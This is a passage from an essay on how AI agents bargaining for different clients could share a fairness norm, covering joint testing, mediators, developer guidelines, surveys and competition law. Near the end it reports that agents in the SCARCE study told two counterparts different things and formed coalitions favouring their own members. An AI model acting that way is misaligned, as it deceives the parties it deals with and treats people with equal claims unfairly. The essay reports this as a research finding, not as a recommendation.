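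Joint testing has the advantage that developers don't have to agree on a norm first. They could let their agents bargain with one another in a sealed environment, count how often negotiations fail, and adjust the agents before release. Torges also considers requiring developers to test each new system against existing ones. Later developers would then adapt their systems to the first developer's, which would produce a common norm but might encourage a race to be first.

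### A neutral mediator

A platform or other outside party could steer developers and their customers towards compatible agents. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026) argue that mediation should begin when people choose which agents to deploy, before the agents interact.

In one of their examples, two firms choose a format for their agents' negotiations. If both choose free-form language, the payoffs are (5, 3). If both choose structured messages, they are (3, 5), and a mismatch gives each firm -2. Without a mediator, the firms may randomise and choose different formats about half the time. A mediator can prevent this by promising to pay 8 to any firm that chooses language when the other doesn't. If its rival chooses structured messages, a firm then gets 6 from language and at most 5 from structured messages. Language is also better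 if the rival chooses language, so both firms choose it and the mediator never has to pay.

The same promise could lead developers to adopt a single division rule if they trust the mediator to pay. But the mediator must first decide which rule to support. In the format example, it could avoid favouring either firm by tossing a coin to choose a format and recommending that format to both. Each firm would then get 4 on average.

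Madmon and Tennenholtz also used average results from bargaining between 13 older language models. They treated the choice of model as a game between two clients, Alice and Bob, and compared the combined payoff with and without a mediator. Restricting both clients to Google's Gemini models raised the total by about 11%, but only if the mediator also excluded one outdated Gemini model. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers for clients who followed the recommendation, raised the total by about 30%. The vouchers cost about 10% of the original total.

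These percentages are calculated, not observed from real clients choosing models or receiving vouchers. They measure the sum of payoffs, which is the utilitarian standard. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a mediator could maximise the Nash product or equality instead. A mediator therefore still has to choose a rule, but if both sides accept its authority, they avoid an endless regress of rules for choosing rules.

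### What guidelines and protocols contain now

Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), when Claude negotiates for one person and another AI agent, possibly another copy of Claude, acts for someone else, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. It should be courteous to agents that are courteous, and it may be suspicious of agents that prove hostile. The guidance doesn't name a division rule. Anthropic expects to give more detailed guidance on settings that involve several AI models.

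OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows a model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and from the specification itself. The model must not act as an enforcer of morality, and it needs an agreed scope, which can include a spending limit, before it acts for a user. These rules on authority and autonomy don't include a division rule either. None of the changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* up to August 2026 concerns bargaining.

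Such a rule would fit naturally among the specification's guidelines, its lowest level of authority. Guidelines are defaults that users can override, even implicitly. OpenAI explains that defaults make models more predictable while leaving developers free to adapt them. One default could be "Aim for equal gains unless the client says otherwise." Without it, two agents could follow their own companies' documents faithfully and still clash as A and B do.

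Protocols for agent commerce mostly cover the steps before bargaining. In October 2026, the software company Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol, which it is developing with Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others. According to *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (Neely, 2026), the standard covers how a customer's agent finds a company, starts a session and signs in. Extensions for payments and finer permissions may follow. None of the announced features addresses how agents should divide the gain from a deal.

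PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single commerce protocol will win, so a norm built into one protocol might not reach agents that use another. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* proposes a negotiation framework on top of two existing protocols, A2A and MCP, which let agents exchange messages and use tools. The paper uses the Nash solution and Rubinstein's model of alternating offers as a benchmark for the results. Developers could use such a benchmark in joint tests without requiring their agents to follow it.

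### What people expect of a model that acts for them

An equal split is the obvious candidate for a default when the parties' positions are interchangeable. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, a January 2026 study of 2,658 people in Britain and the United States, supports that choice. In its first experiment, British participants rated 11 ways for a person, or a language model acting for that person, to divide £10 in the dictator game. They earned a bonus for matching the most common rating, which encouraged them to report the shared norm rather than their own opinion.

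Giving away half received the highest average rating whether the decision-maker was a person or a model, so people didn't think that a model should, on the whole, be more generous than its client. But they judged the model more harshly for the same behaviour, rating it significantly lower for eight of the 11 divisions, including the equal one. The largest gap, for giving away £4, was about 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1.

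The second experiment asked Americans about refusals in the ultimatum game. They accepted a model's refusals as readily as a person's, and they were more accepting of a person who refused an offer above half when the offer came from a model rather than from another person. The researchers hadn't expected this difference to appear mainly for generous offers, and it is unclear why people would find a generous offer from a model easier to turn down.

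Participants in the study rated what society considers appropriate, which may differ from what a client with money at stake would want from their own agent. The researchers suggest that people may rely too heavily on language models even if they know the social downsides. The experiments also used a plain sum of money, so they don't show whether A and B should equalise their dollars or their utility.

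### Collusion and loyalty

Competing companies that agree on how their products will bargain may look like a cartel. Torges points out that competition law applies to self-regulation as well as to mergers, but leaves open how far it would restrict such coordination.

Whether a norm would harm customers depends on how it treats rival offers. Suppose an item costs a seller $60 and is worth $100 to a buyer. Splitting the gains equally would give a price of $80. If another seller offers the same item for $65, the buyer would gain $35 without this deal, so only $5 is left to divide and an equal split gives a price of $62.50. The other seller can respond in the same way, and the price falls towards $60. A norm that counts rival offers in the disagreement point therefore preserves competition, while one that made every seller ask for $80 would suppress it. Developing the norm openly through a standards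 body would make it easier to check how it treats rival offers, though it wouldn't settle the legal question.

Clients could object that an agent bound by a norm isn't fully loyal to them. B might ask why its agent should accept $33.33 when a tougher one could demand $38.20. The tougher demand is better for B only if the other side accepts it more than about 93% of the time. Under a utilitarian norm, however, B would get just $6.25, and demanding the egalitarian $60.96 would be better for B if the other side accepted about a third of the time. An agent can therefore follow a norm and still be loyal when the norm costs the client little compared with the risk of breakdown, which rules out norms that treat one side very badly.

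Developers could also let clients override the default. OpenAI has explained that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality at a very broad level. A default that clients can change avoids much of that problem. If most clients changed it in their own favour, the clashes would return, but Neely expects most customers in agent commerce to accept the recommended settings. Neely's forecast is about permissions, though, and people may pay more attention to a setting that affects the price.

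### Outsiders and lock-in

Agents that don't follow a shared norm may try to exploit those that do. But a norm can specify what an agent should refuse as well as what it should offer. If B's agent insists on the Nash split, an outsider that demands more than $66.67 gets nothing. A more forgiving norm could accept such demands just rarely enough to make them unprofitable, as Yudkowsky proposed. Such norms deter only outsiders that can learn about them in time, which is a reason to publish them.

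A default could also entrench one culture's idea of fairness. The largest companies are concentrated in a few countries, and the survey of 60 countries found wide disagreement about whether people may keep gains from luck. Developers could instead agree on a set of acceptable rules, but they would then need a way to choose among them, such as a shared coin toss.

Training already pushes many models towards equal splits, so fairness norms wouldn't be neutral even if developers agreed on nothing. An explicit default would at least be easier to criticise and revise. Anthropic observes that specific rules make models more predictable and testable, but that models can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. A review date and an exception for unusual cases would reduce that risk and help to avoid early commitments that rule out later safe Pareto improvements.

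### Could markets or the agents settle it?

Some people would leave bargaining norms to competition. Customers might abandon agents that keep losing deals, and developers would copy whatever worked. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that markets often correct themselves and that badly designed intervention can do harm. They want researchers to work out which conditions justify a mediator.

Their own example shows how self-interest can leave both sides worse off. Two clients each choose a strong or a cheap model to bargain over a contract, and the second can also add a tool that improves its bargaining position. Both choose the cheap model, and the second adds the tool, because those choices give each client the best result whatever the other does. Each client gets 3.90. If both had chosen the strong model and the second had not added the tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23. Market pressure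 doesn't correct this, because each client is already making its best choice.

A market can solve a dispute over norms somewhat more easily, since everyone gains by matching the custom once it exists. A few thousand failed deals might be acceptable in online shopping while a custom forms, but a single failure in a confrontation between states could be a catastrophe, and there may be no second chance to learn from it.

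Capable agents might also work out norms among themselves. *Full-Stack Alignment* is pessimistic about agents that lack a shared understanding of values, but *SCARCE* (2026) gives some grounds for hope. It describes coding agents that negotiate the order in which they use a scarce resource. They can converge on norms such as serving the earliest deadline first, and one agent argued that the order of arrival was "not a merit signal". However, *SCARCE* also describes agents that tell two counterparts different things to get their way, and coalitions that favour their own members over others with equally good claims.

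Those agents had repeated rounds to settle on a norm. Agents from different companies may meet only once, and training may have already committed each one to a norm. Being more capable would not by itself resolve their conflict over which norm to use. The case for agreeing in advance is therefore strongest for rare, high-stakes bargaining. Developers could start with joint tests and a published default for cases where the parties' positions are interchangeable. This would commit them to little while they learned how often their agents clash.
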